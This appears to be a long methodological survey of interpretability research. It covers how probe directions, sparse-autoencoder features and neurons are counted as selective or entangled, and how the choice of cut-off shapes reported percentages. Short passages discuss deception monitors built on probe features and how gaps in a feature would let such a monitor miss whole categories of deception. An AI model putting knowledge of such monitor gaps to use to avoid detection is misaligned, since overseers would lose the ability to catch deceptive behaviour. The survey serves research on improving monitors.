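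The overlap percentage depends heavily on the number of concepts. In DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories, the overlap in the model was only about 9%, but a unit counts as shared only if it is on all 14 lists, so a unit on 13 of them counts as unshared.

Ranking by average activation also favours units whose values are high on every text. One coordinate that Fereidouni and colleagues plotted had values between about 120 and 240 on news articles, while another stayed between about −20 and 20. A coordinate like the first can make every topic's list without responding to any of the topics.

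Fereidouni and colleagues themselves object that overlap treats every shared unit as equally entangled. For example, a unit on both lists might have a value near 10 on sports articles and near 20 on business articles, so we can tell from its value which kind of article the model is reading. Another unit on both lists might have a value near 15 for either topic, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

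### Comparing the distributions

They therefore compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. For k concepts, the separability score is

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k],

where fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations for concept i, M is the equal mixture of all k distributions and H is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the concepts are equally common, D² is the share of the information about the concept that the unit's activation provides. The table gives the average score over all units.

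| Texts | Concepts | Model's coordinates | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

For news topics, squaring the averages gives roughly 13% of the available information for a typical coordinate and 50% for a typical feature of the larger autoencoder. The autoencoder for a second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B, also scored higher than that model's coordinates on every dataset.

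But a unit can be separable without being selective. One with a different level for each of the four news topics scores 1, although it responds to all of them. A unit that is 1 on sports and 0 on the other three topics is perfectly selective, but H(M) is then 0.81 bits and D is √(0.81/2) = 0.64. Fereidouni and colleagues partly correct for this by giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. Sparse-autoencoder features can qualify because they are off most of the time, but a coordinate of the activation can't, however selective it is, because it is almost never exactly zero. This rule may explain some of the autoencoders' advantage.

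The same study also erased concepts and measured the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the others. Setting the most active features to zero was not selective at all for parts of speech. In the larger autoencoder, accuracy fell by 67.6 points on the target and by the same amount, on average, on the others. A gentler method, which weakens each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept, lowered accuracy by 58.1 points on the target and 27.8 on the others. When applied to the model's own coordinates, this method lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on the target and 5.1 on the others.

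The autoencoder scores higher on the study's measure, the difference between target and off-target damage (30 points to 22), but the model's own coordinates score higher on the ratio of the two (5.4 to 2.1). The difference favors strong interventions, while the ratio favors narrow ones. With the gentler method, the larger autoencoder has the higher difference on all five datasets but the higher ratio on only three.

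### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders may also have less overlap because their features are narrower. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a task with unambiguous answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, they found feature splitting, with one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. Sparse probes reveal the split because a probe allowed to use both features identifies L-words much better than a probe limited to one.

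Splitting is fairly harmless, since both features are easy to recognise. Feature absorption is more serious. Another autoencoder had a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S and fired on most of them. It did not fire on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead.

Chanin and colleagues showed that this second feature had taken over the function of the first. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. Deleting the second feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the answer, but had no significant effect if they first removed the feature's component along the probe direction.

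Absorption is caused by the penalty that makes an autoencoder use few features at a time. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and the word "short" produces the activation p + c. An autoencoder with one feature for each must activate both at strength 1, so a penalty on total strength is 2. If the "short" feature instead points along (p + c)/√2, it can reproduce the activation alone at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The S feature stays inactive, and the reconstruction is still perfect. This works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". In a small simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

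Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Sparser autoencoders tended to produce first-letter features with high precision and low recall, which were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. No autoencoder matched a logistic-regression probe at identifying first letters.

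An overlap count doesn't detect this problem. The S feature looks selective because it fires on S-words and little else, but the count doesn't show whether it misses any S-words. A monitor built on a deception feature with similar gaps could raise few false alarms and still miss whole categories of deception. The "short" feature looks even more selective because it fires on a single word, but it adds both the word's meaning and its first letter to the activation.

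### Are neurons entangled at all?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. This is weak evidence for superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition would explain these neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In one, the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Suppose positive sentiment raises two neurons by 1 each, while past tense raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and a linear probe can read each one without interference.

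*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that the field misread its main examples of superposition. The essay's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together, this change should not have separated them. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for coarser concepts, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that combined unrelated ones.

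Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the percentages change with the threshold for counting weak activations. They also depend on counting poles rather than neurons, since a neuron that activates positively for boats and negatively for legal terms counts as two poles with one job each. A linear probe that uses this neuron would read both concepts along a single axis.

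The count depends just as much on what a researcher considers one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew during training. A researcher whose list of concepts included both letter pairs and home repairs would call the same neuron polysemantic.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. They report that:

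- setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%;
- most neurons had a single role, or one role that was far more important causally than the others;
- with an automatically written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

This is good evidence that we can describe the strong activations of many neurons, and the study acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic. The 95% figure is less informative about selectivity, because random text is an easy comparison, for the same reason that random words are poor negatives for a politician probe. A description that listed two unrelated triggers could also accurately predict the neuron's response to both.

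The first result concerns sparsity, which also differs from selectivity. A model could use few neurons on each token even if every neuron served several concepts on different tokens. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models.

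inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. No one has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

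The choice of text raises a similar concern, because a neuron that has one role on ordinary text might have another on text that researchers didn't sample. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models behave outside their training data.

### Interference between weights

Anthropic's recent evidence for superposition concerns connections rather than neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) looked for connections in a one-layer model that are irrelevant or harmful to its predictions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had studied such connections in artificial networks.

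The one-layer model has 4,096 tokens, and each can directly raise or lower the score of each possible next token, which makes about 16.8 million connections. The model passes everything through 256 dimensions and computes these connections from two matrices of about a million numbers each, so it can't set every connection separately, and some come out wrong. For example, the last step in completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" is to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this connection has on the prediction makes the prediction worse.

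Harmful connections like this one are fairly weak in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson measured each connection's effect on the output and on the loss. The connections with the largest effects on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But removing the rest of the interference would not leave a simple model, because nearly half of the connections they sampled were helpful on average.

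The connection from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the MLP, so it would exist even if every neuron in the model were monosemantic. It shows that representing many tokens in few dimensions produces unwanted overlap, which is the central claim of the superposition account. It comes from a model with only 2.9 million parameters and does not show how many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, so it is compatible with Cammarata's estimate.

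### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Researchers who study the same neurons can measure different things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's Fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but the tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

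Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are selective. It also leaves out closely related concepts, such as the word and first letter that the feature for "short" adds, so a similar feature would probably not count as entangled here. A neuron can also add a single concept while firing on many kinds of text, as the "John" neuron does.

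Counts based on activation and counts based on contribution therefore measure different things. A monitor for password cracking that relied on the "John" neuron would also flag text about the Gospels, so the neuron does not detect password cracking selectively. It could still selectively influence whether the model produces the word "John". Tigges and colleagues likewise put a neuron's role in the computation first and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Practical tests fit this distinction between detection and influence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

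Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the activation, so their figures are consistent with all of this. Those coordinates could overlap by 38% even if each MLP neuron added only a single concept.

These counts don't measure how often probe directions are entangled. Every neuron in an earlier layer affects a probe's score unless the vector it adds is perpendicular to the probe's direction, so a probe can be badly entangled even if each vector stands for exactly one concept. A probe can also be selective when each vector stands for several concepts, as in the two-neuron example with sentiment and tense.

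## How cut-offs turn scores into percentages

To count entangled probe directions, a researcher needs a rule that turns each direction's off-target scores into a yes-or-no label. Suppose that ten directions have these largest off-target AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61, 0.63, 0.68, 0.74, 0.85.

| Cut-off | Share entangled |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
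| 0.65 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 20% |

The model is the same in every row. Half of the directions score between 0.55 and 0.65, so small changes in the scores also affect the percentage. If every score rose by 0.03, the share that passes a cut-off of 0.60 would go from 50% to 70%.

AUROC is popular partly because it needs no cut-off on the probe's own score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because no single threshold suits both logistic probes, whose scores centre on zero, and difference-of-means probes, whose scores do not. Labelling the directions as selective or entangled afterwards still requires a cut-off.

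### The number of off-target concepts

A direction that tracks only its target will still look entangled now and then by chance. If each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among m off-target concepts is

1 − 0.95^m,

which is 23% for 5 concepts and 64% for 20. A researcher who tests 20 concepts and calls a direction entangled after any significant result should therefore expect to report 64% in a model with no entangled directions at all.

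The usual remedy for false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate allowed for each test by the number of tests. With 20 concepts and 100 examples per class, it raises the AUROC cut-off from about 0.58 to 0.62 and brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The higher cut-off also excludes weaker real overlaps. If the off-target concepts are correlated, as sadness and anger are, the correction is stricter than necessary.

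No correction for false positives makes percentages from lists of different lengths comparable, because directions also have more real overlaps with a longer list. If each direction has an independent 5% chance of truly overlapping with any given concept, about 23% of directions will be entangled with at least one concept on a list of 5, and 64% with at least one on a list of 20. The share of direction-concept pairs that are entangled is 5% in both cases, so it is the better figure for comparing studies.

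### Maximum, mean or ratio

The largest off-target score grows with the number of concepts tested, even for a perfectly selective direction. With 100 examples per class and independent tests, the maximum for such a direction is typically 0.56 over 5 concepts and 0.59 over 20, if scores below 0.5 are treated as equally far above it.

The mean has the opposite problem, because a long enough list of concepts makes an entangled direction look selective. For example, a direction with an off-target AUROC of 0.85 for formality and 0.50 for every other concept has a mean of 0.57 over 5 concepts but only 0.52 over 20.

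Mueller and colleagues' selectivity ratio divides the effect of steering on the target concept by the sum of its effects on the other concepts tested, so it falls as more concepts are added. If steering moves the target by 1 and five other concepts by 0.2 each, the ratio is 1. With ten other concepts it is 0.5, although the effect on each concept is the same. They set no cut-off, but if they had required a ratio above 1, no feature would have passed in ten of their twelve settings.

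*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also uses sums, dividing the total of a damage matrix's diagonal by the total of everything off the diagonal. If each edit damages all K languages equally, this ratio is 1/(K − 1), which is 0.25 for 5 languages and 0.05 for 21. Dividing the average on-target effect by the average off-target effect would give 1 in both cases.

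### Sample size

For an AUROC near 0.5 with n examples in each class, the standard error is about 1/√(6n), which is 0.04 for 100 examples per class and 0.013 for 1,000. If a direction's true off-target AUROC is 0.57 and the cut-off is 0.60, the direction has about a 23% chance of being labelled "entangled" in a single test with 100 examples per class, and about a 1% chance with 1,000. Small samples cause the most mislabelling when each direction is tested on many concepts. At a cut-off of 0.60, about 25% of perfectly selective directions would fail on at least one of 20 concepts with 100 examples per class, and almost none would with 400.

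Some researchers use statistical significance as the cut-off, so more directions count as entangled as the amount of data grows. With 10,000 examples per class, an off-target AUROC of 0.51 differs significantly from chance, though it hardly matters in practice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a small difference that is highly significant. On one test of whether features respond to a single concept, the dominant quarter of each autoencoder's features averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, a difference of 2.3 points with a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁸.

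### Correcting for labelling errors

If a researcher knows how often the labels are wrong, the observed share can be corrected. Let sensitivity be the share of truly entangled directions that get the label "entangled", and specificity the share of truly selective ones that get the label "selective". Then

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 50% of directions as entangled, the corrected share is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2/0.6, or 33%. For example, if 10 of 30 directions are entangled, the test correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 6 of the other 20, for a total of 15, or 50%.

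A specificity of 0.7 isn't unusually low, since false alarms alone would reduce it to 0.77 with five independent, uncorrected tests at the 5% level, and to 0.36 with twenty. Researchers can estimate the rates of false alarms and misses by testing cases where they know the answer. For instance, they can add a known amount of a nuisance direction to a clean direction and count how often the test detects it.

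The correction also magnifies sampling error in the observed share, by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, with the rates above. An observed share of 25% would give a corrected share of −8%, a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

Mislabelled texts have the opposite effect. If 10% of the texts in each formality class belong to the other class, and the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score, every formality AUROC moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. A direction with a true AUROC of 0.62 then has a measured AUROC of just under 0.60 and passes.

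### Cut-offs based on rank

Neuron studies often select a fixed proportion of the highest-scoring neurons instead of setting a cut-off score. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* for 46 tasks in the domains of language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In six models, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect on the answer to each task and listed the top neurons for that task. They measured the overlap between each pair of lists as the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either list.

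| Neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons at every cut-off in the table, and the difference between the two columns is highly significant in each row, but its size depends on the cut-off. The headline figure of more than fourfold comes from the 0.1% row. In the last row, tasks in the same domain share only somewhat more neurons.

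Han and colleagues suggest that the most influential neurons are the most specialised, and that larger lists overlap more by chance. Chance seems to explain little of the decline. If two lists are each drawn at random from the same neurons and each contain a fraction q of them, they overlap by about q/(2 − q), which is 2.6% at q = 5%. Subtracting that 2.6% from both columns changes the last ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5.

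The share of neurons that pass a rank rule can also depend on the mix of test texts. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, calls a neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. Half of the 6,000 passages were in Tamil script. If the strongest activations fell in passages at random, 0.6% of neurons would pass, compared with 41% in a corpus that was three-quarters Tamil.

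The report's baseline is a Gemma model with random weights, which is a better comparison than coin tosses. In that model, 2.5% of neurons passed the cut-off, compared with 44% in the Tamil model and 14% in each of three trained Gemma models. These differences are much too large for the baseline to explain. But the largest Gemma model has more Tamil-selective neurons than the Tamil model (177,434 to 112,978), so the ranking depends on whether one compares counts or percentages.

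*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* sets its cut-off at a percentile of each model's scores, because the scores differ between models. The choice of percentile largely determines the share of neurons that pass, so comparing that share across models reveals little.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, don't assign labels. They measured how much safety features overlap with features for the prompt's language, and reported each value both raw and as a number of standard deviations from the model's average. The standardized values show where in a model the overlap is high. Comparing the amount of overlap between models requires the raw values, because each model's standardized values average zero.

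### Cut-offs fixed in advance and cut-offs fitted to the data

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to detect questions that have no answer and tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on others. Before the first run, they wrote down the rule that a model shows "dissociation" if the average AUROC on other datasets is at most 0.65 or at least 0.20 below the AUROC on the probe's own dataset.

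Four of six models met the rule, all because of the drop, since no model's average was as low as 0.65. Based on the published figures, five models would have met it if the required drop had been 0.15, and none if it had been 0.25. The count also depended on the choice of layer, and all six models met the original rule when the layer was chosen from the training dataset alone.

Kamiński and colleagues fixed the rule in advance, so they couldn't choose the most convenient of these answers, but the answer still wasn't stable. They reported that the verdict held in only 93% of resampled datasets for one of the four models and 87% for another. After further checks, they left unresolved whether models represent one kind of unanswerable question separately.

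An independent researcher instead fitted a cut-off to the results in a study of directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The study's necessity check deletes the direction and measures whether the behaviour becomes rarer. Steering worked in all eight combinations of model, behaviour and fitting method, but deletion worked in only four. According to the write-up, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the study's results list one at 0.49.

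The researcher suspected that the difference of means contained a nuisance, so they removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes, recomputed the difference, and measured the cosine similarity between the original and new versions.

1. If the cosine is at least 0.80, delete the original direction. Otherwise delete the refitted one.
2. Compute a 95% interval for the change in the behaviour.
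3. If the interval excludes zero on the expected side, accept the direction. If not, raise an alarm.

In Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54. Deleting the original direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while deleting the refitted one lowered it by 17. Across 22 cases, the procedure found all 17 directions that worked and flagged the other 5.

The researcher chose the 0.80 cut-off after seeing these 22 cases. None of them had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any cut-off in that gap gives the same decisions, but the cases provide no evidence about how to classify a new direction at 0.70. The rule's perfect record on these cases doesn't show how well it will do on others, and the researcher is least confident in the claim that it transfers to other behaviours.

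The third step also flags directions with no effect and directions with too little data in the same way. Even a clear absence of effect wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept, because Jiang showed that deleting one direction usually leaves the information in place. Jiang's variance rule at least allows a third outcome, in which a direction is left unclassified.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a cut-off on its probe's scores to sort texts into tests and ordinary use. The study picked the layer with the highest AUROC on 120 held-out texts, then set the cut-off at the score that best separated those same texts. The resulting balanced accuracy of 0.77 is therefore too optimistic as an estimate for new texts, and the study reports it only as a description.

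Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared each neuron's activation on two senses of a word, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river. They divided the difference between the two means by the spread within each sense, which gives Cohen's d. They called neurons selective if d was above 2, and blind if d was below 0.5 and their activation was above the median. They attribute these cut-offs to the standard conventions for d, but a "large" effect conventionally starts at 0.8, not 2.

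For normally distributed activations, a d of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and a d of 0.5 corresponds to 0.64. With a cut-off of d = 0.5, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.63 could therefore count as insensitive to the distinction, while a researcher using an AUROC cut-off of 0.60 would call a probe direction with the same score entangled.

The minimum of five sentences per sense is also small for these cut-offs. With only five sentences per sense, and again assuming bell-shaped activations, a neuron with no real preference would exceed the 0.5 cut-off about 45% of the time and the 2 cut-off about 1.3% of the time. Fewer than 1% of neurons counted as selective, so chance could account for some of them, but not all. In GPT-2, disabling the neurons selective for one sense hurt predictions for that sense more than for the other, and the gap was two to eight times as large as when disabling random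 neurons.

### Null directions

A cut-off is easier to interpret if it is based on directions that shouldn't track the concept. In the evaluation-awareness study, ten random directions had an average AUROC of 0.48 on the 120 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Roughly a third of random directions would therefore fall outside 0.40 to 0.60, although an estimate from ten directions is rough. Sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.05 for two classes of equal size, so the theoretical baseline isn't enough.

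The range of effects from random directions also differs between models. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), 95% of random directions had a measured effect within 0.075 of zero in Llama-3.1-8B, but within about 0.03 in Qwen2.5-14B for the same pair of datasets. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would be too low for Llama and higher than necessary for Qwen.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three kinds of null direction. Their real vector, which steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, had an average effect of 4.23. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed neutral text equally.

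| Null directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of effect | Number above 4.23 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| The real vector's text pairs, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set a limit of p < 0.01 in advance, so the vector failed against the third kind. With the more common limit of 0.05, its average effect would have passed against all three. A second measure, based on the items with the weakest effects, failed against all three by a wide margin. They treat a failure as a lack of evidence that the vector is specific to its concept, not as evidence that it isn't.

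The third kind of null direction, built like Noël's content-free control, is hard to beat because many of these directions resemble the real vector. If the text pairs differ mostly along one line, the average of their differences will lie near that line, in either direction, whatever signs the differences are given. A quarter of these null directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. More text pairs don't necessarily help, because the spread of the cosines depends mainly on the proportion of each difference that lies along the average.

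Noël's measure gives a direction and its reverse the same score, so some of the control directions may likewise have scored well because they still contained the concept.

With B null directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Henry used ten random directions per concept, so no single concept could have a p-value below 0.09, however large its effect. Luo and colleagues began with 100, but after correcting for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 0.03, so no result could meet their cut-off of 0.01.

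*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) counts two directions as coupled if their cosine exceeds the null's 95th percentile by 0.05. In one model that percentile was 0.41, so the cut-off was 0.46. A cut-off this high protects against false claims of entanglement, but it makes separation easy to claim, because two directions with a cosine of 0.40 would count as uncoupled. The paper reports the cut-off as the smallest effect the test could have detected, which lets readers judge how much weight to give a negative result.

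The table compares these cut-offs with the ones Sadeghi and Becker used for transfer between models, which left nine of twelve pairs inconclusive.

| Source | What the label decides | Cut-off | Where it came from | Fixed in advance? | Inconclusive class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiński and colleagues | Whether probes fail to transfer | Mean AUROC ≤ 0.65 or drop ≥ 0.20 | Chosen by hand | Yes | No |
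| Sadeghi and Becker | Whether models share a direction | ≥ 0.8 strong, < 0.5 weak | Round values | Yes | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether a steering effect is specific | Adjusted p < 0.01 | Null directions | Yes | Yes, any failure |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Whether two directions are coupled | 95th percentile + 0.05 | Null directions plus a margin | Yes | No, but gives a detection limit |
| Ait Hou and Hwa | Whether a neuron distinguishes word senses | d > 2 selective, d < 0.5 blind | Attributed to convention | Unclear | Middle range has no label |
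| *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* | Whether a text is a test | Probe score of 2.906 | Best split of the same texts | No | No |
| Independent researcher | Which direction to delete | Cosine of 0.80 | Gap in the same data | No | No |

### The case against labels and the case for them

Any cut-off discards information about how far apart scores are. With a cut-off of 0.60, the directions in the opening example that score 0.59 and 0.61 get opposite labels, though the gap is only half a standard error with 100 examples per class. The directions that score 0.61 and 0.85 get the same label.

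Han and colleagues found that disabling the neurons for one physical-reasoning task hurt other physical-reasoning tasks 3.9 times as much as tasks in other domains (p = 0.021). For social reasoning, the ratio was 4.0 (p = 0.074). With the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the physical-reasoning result counts as significant, although its ratio is slightly lower.

Replacing scores with labels also discards information. If the scores follow a bell curve, labels split at the median multiply the linear correlation with any other variable, such as layer depth, by 0.80, so detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many directions. If only 10% of directions are labelled "entangled", the correlation is multiplied by less than 0.6.

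Neuroscientists who label brain cells have the same problem near the cut-off. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, call a mouse neuron selective for a behaviour if the link has a p-value below 0.001 and carries at least 0.04 bits of information. Using recordings in which they had broken the link between neurons and behaviour, they estimated that only 2% to 3% of the accepted links were false. Yet an older method confirmed only 60% of the neurons that theirs identified as responding to the animal's location, compared with 94% of the 100 most significant ones. The methods disagree mainly about weak cells, so a percentage that includes many of them depends heavily on the method.

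The argument for labels is that people have to make decisions, such as whether to deploy a monitor, and a score of 0.61 alone isn't enough to decide. The cut-off should then be based on the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a deception monitor raises false alarms on 1% of harmless informal texts, and its scores on harmless formal and informal texts follow bell curves of equal spread. If the monitor's off-target AUROC for formality among harmless texts is 0.60, it will flag 2.5% of the harmless formal texts. At 0.71, it will flag 6%. An engineer who can accept twice as many false alarms on formal texts as on informal ones therefore needs a cut-off of about 0.58. For a monitor that flags only 0.1% of informal texts, the same tolerance gives a cut-off of about 0.56.

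A general claim that "30% of directions are entangled" has no particular use, so there are no consequences to weigh when choosing the cut-off. For this kind of research, the scores are more useful than the labels.

### Reporting a share

The simplest improvement is to publish every off-target score, or at least a histogram, so readers can apply their own cut-off. A plot of the share against the cut-off is nearly as good. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* plots its measure of redundancy between features this way, against the cosine above which two features count as redundant, with a 95% interval and a line for the value expected by chance. A flat curve would mean the cut-off hardly matters. In the opening example, the curve is steepest between 0.55 and 0.65, where a researcher would be tempted to put the cut-off.

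The percentage of entangled directions needs its own confidence interval. If five of ten directions are entangled, the share is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%, even if every label is right. Testing the ten directions on 20 concepts gives 200 scores, but the sample is still ten directions, so a bootstrap should resample whole directions. Gangloff applies the same principle to mathematical structures, resampling the structures rather than pairs of them.

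A direction's off-target scores may show no significant difference from chance only because the sample is tiny, so that result isn't enough to call the direction selective. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is negligible, with the whole confidence interval inside a set margin. Klein used one, with a margin of 0.01, to decide which probes were equally accurate.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a rule with three verdicts. An effect is supported if its interval excludes zero in the predicted direction, refuted if the interval lies inside a band fixed in advance, and inconclusive otherwise. The first condition needs a change for probe directions because, with enough data, an off-target AUROC of 0.51 would differ from chance and also lie inside a band of 0.45 to 0.55, making the effect both supported and refuted. The contradiction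 disappears if a direction counts as entangled only when the whole interval lies outside the band.

Testing for equivalence takes a lot of data. With 100 examples per class, a 90% interval extends 0.067 to each side, which is too wide to fit inside the equivalence band, so no direction can be labelled "selective". A perfectly selective direction needs about 570 examples per class for an 80% chance of passing on one concept, and about 1,170 for the same chance of passing on all of 20 independent concepts. The test needs no correction for the number of concepts, because a direction has to pass on all of them.

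Some rules need no cut-off. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) required the intended effect to be larger than every other effect. It tested three behavioural scores, rather than probe directions, for models that answer questions about images. Each way of corrupting the input was meant to move one score more than the other two. The intended score moved most in 18 of 48 checks, barely more than the 16 expected by chance if the scores were interchangeable.

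This rule still depends on the units of the scores. One of the three scores can reach a maximum beyond which it cannot rise, and it passed only 2 of its 16 checks. The rule is also lenient, because a sentiment probe with an AUROC of 0.96 for sentiment and 0.90 for formality would pass. It works best as a minimum requirement, reported with the size of the gap.

A report also has to list the choices made before the cut-off, such as layers, prompts and token handling, which strongly affected Noël's scores. A usable report might read, with invented numbers, "Of 40 directions tested on 20 concepts with 1,200 examples per class, 11 were entangled, 20 selective and 9 inconclusive for a band of 0.45 to 0.55." A reader can then calculate that between 28% and 50% of the tested directions are entangled, depending on how many of the inconclusive ones are.
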